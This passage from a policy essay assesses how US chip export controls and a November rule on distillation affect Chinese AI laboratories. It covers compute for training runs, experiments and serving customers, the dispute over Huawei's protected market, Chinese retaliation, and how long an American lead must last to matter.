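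Chinese laboratories might have far less compute than American ones even if they could buy any chip, because most of them have less to spend. Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek's problem was the bans on chip shipments, not money, which is good evidence for one company with a rich owner. The same is probably true of Alibaba, but start-ups like Zhipu may be short of both money and chips. If the controls account for a threefold difference out of a tenfold gap in compute, they have caused about five months of delay by the earlier calculation, but the threefold figure is only a guess.

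The November rule could provide a clearer test, because it has a definite date and removes a source that laboratories are known to use. But OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation in the same year, and Z.ai's late GLM-5.5 already shows how hard it will be to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of those defences.

### Training runs, customers and experiments

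A chip shortage affects some of a laboratory's uses for chips more than others. The table shows roughly how many H200s it takes to complete a training run in three months if each chip achieves about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40% of its top speed.

| Training run | Operations | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 |
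| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| Grok 4 (speculative) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 |

Even the low estimate of smuggling in 2024 would have supplied enough chips to train several models like Kimi K2.5. A large Chinese company could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations if it used most of its best chips. Export controls can make such runs slower and more expensive, but could prevent them only if the controls had almost no gaps.

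Experiments are more vulnerable, because at most laboratories they use more compute than final runs, and a shortage forces researchers to drop ideas. This should hurt originators more than fast followers, who can skip some of the failures. If that is right, the controls hinder China more in taking the lead than in staying close behind. But the November rule may affect experiments less than training runs. A Chinese laboratory could apparently still rent several hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. These chips would be hard to combine for one large run (a single allotment of 760 H200s would take about seven months to train Kimi K2.5) but would work well for separate experiments.

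The chips needed to serve customers increase in proportion to use, so a shortage limits how many people and companies a Chinese laboratory can supply, and therefore its income. It limits the spread of Chinese models much less, because most of the best ones are open-weight. A cloud company in Texas or Frankfurt can download Kimi K3 and run it on chips that Moonshot could not buy, although Moonshot may earn little from those customers. The shortage matters more within China, and it would also matter more if AI systems did most of a laboratory's research.

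### The dispute over controls

Anthropic is among the most prominent supporters of export controls. Seth reports that Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that virtually all leading Chinese laboratories now distil American models, and that the company wants the controls tightened. Anthropic gains commercially if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Chhabra also attributes the loss of half the American lead to distillation, which is an argument for blocking the accounts used for it at least as much as for withholding chips. But the two policies support each other, because a laboratory with little compute gains most from copying and also needs chips to train on the copied answers.

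Some critics think scarcity has made Chinese laboratories better. The usual example is DeepSeek, although its founder, Liang, would clearly have preferred to have the chips. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the H800's slow links by reserving part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, and they used multi-head latent attention to save memory. Companies with plenty of chips have less reason to do such work. But DeepSeek published these methods, so American laboratories can use them on far more hardware and, if Pilz, Heim and Brown are right, may gain more from them than Chinese laboratories do.

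A more serious objection is that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips may buy from Huawei instead, giving it income and customers who help it fix its software. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and that restrictions on chipmaking machines keep that industry's output small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, enough to fill two data centres the size of the one xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. In November 2026, Ahmed still listed immature Chinese chips and their software among the laboratories' difficulties.

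Both sides could be right at different times. While Huawei's output is small, selling H200s to China would add a lot of compute and would hardly slow Huawei. If that output grows quickly, the chip ban will matter less each year and the lost customers will be hard to win back. Supporters of the MATCH Act want to prevent that growth by restricting chipmaking machines, an approach that depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The Dutch machine maker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

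Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the three bills would harm the American AI chip industry. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a ban on Blackwell chips would reduce its future sales more than its current ones. While chips are scarce, it can also sell them elsewhere. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. If the new rule caused part of that fall, data centre owners are paying some of the rule's cost, and American laboratories may get cheaper compute.

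China can also retaliate. Chow (2026) reports China's objections to the three bills in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Controls that a president can trade away are less useful for planning, which is one reason some members of Congress want them in law.

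### How long a delay would have to be

Businesses that use AI for routine work will often accept a model that is half a year old if it costs a fraction as much, so a delay of three to six months, roughly what Moonshot's forecast implies, would not win many of them for American companies. Such a delay matters more to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which charge high prices for the hardest tasks.

A lead of a few months can be very useful for computer security. A company that gets a strong model before attackers do can search its own software for flaws and repair them. The White House started a programme in July 2026 to coordinate this work with AI companies. Six months would be enough to fix widely used browsers and operating systems, but not enough for hospitals or power stations that take years to replace old equipment.

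Armed forces also take years to buy and adopt new systems, so a lead of several months in models gives them little unless they can put each new model to use quickly. A lead would matter more if AI speeds up AI research. At the frontier's current pace, a six-month delay equals seven ECI points, and it would equal more if progress accelerated again. A government could also use the lead to give its laboratories more time to test models before release, but only as many months as the lead lasts.
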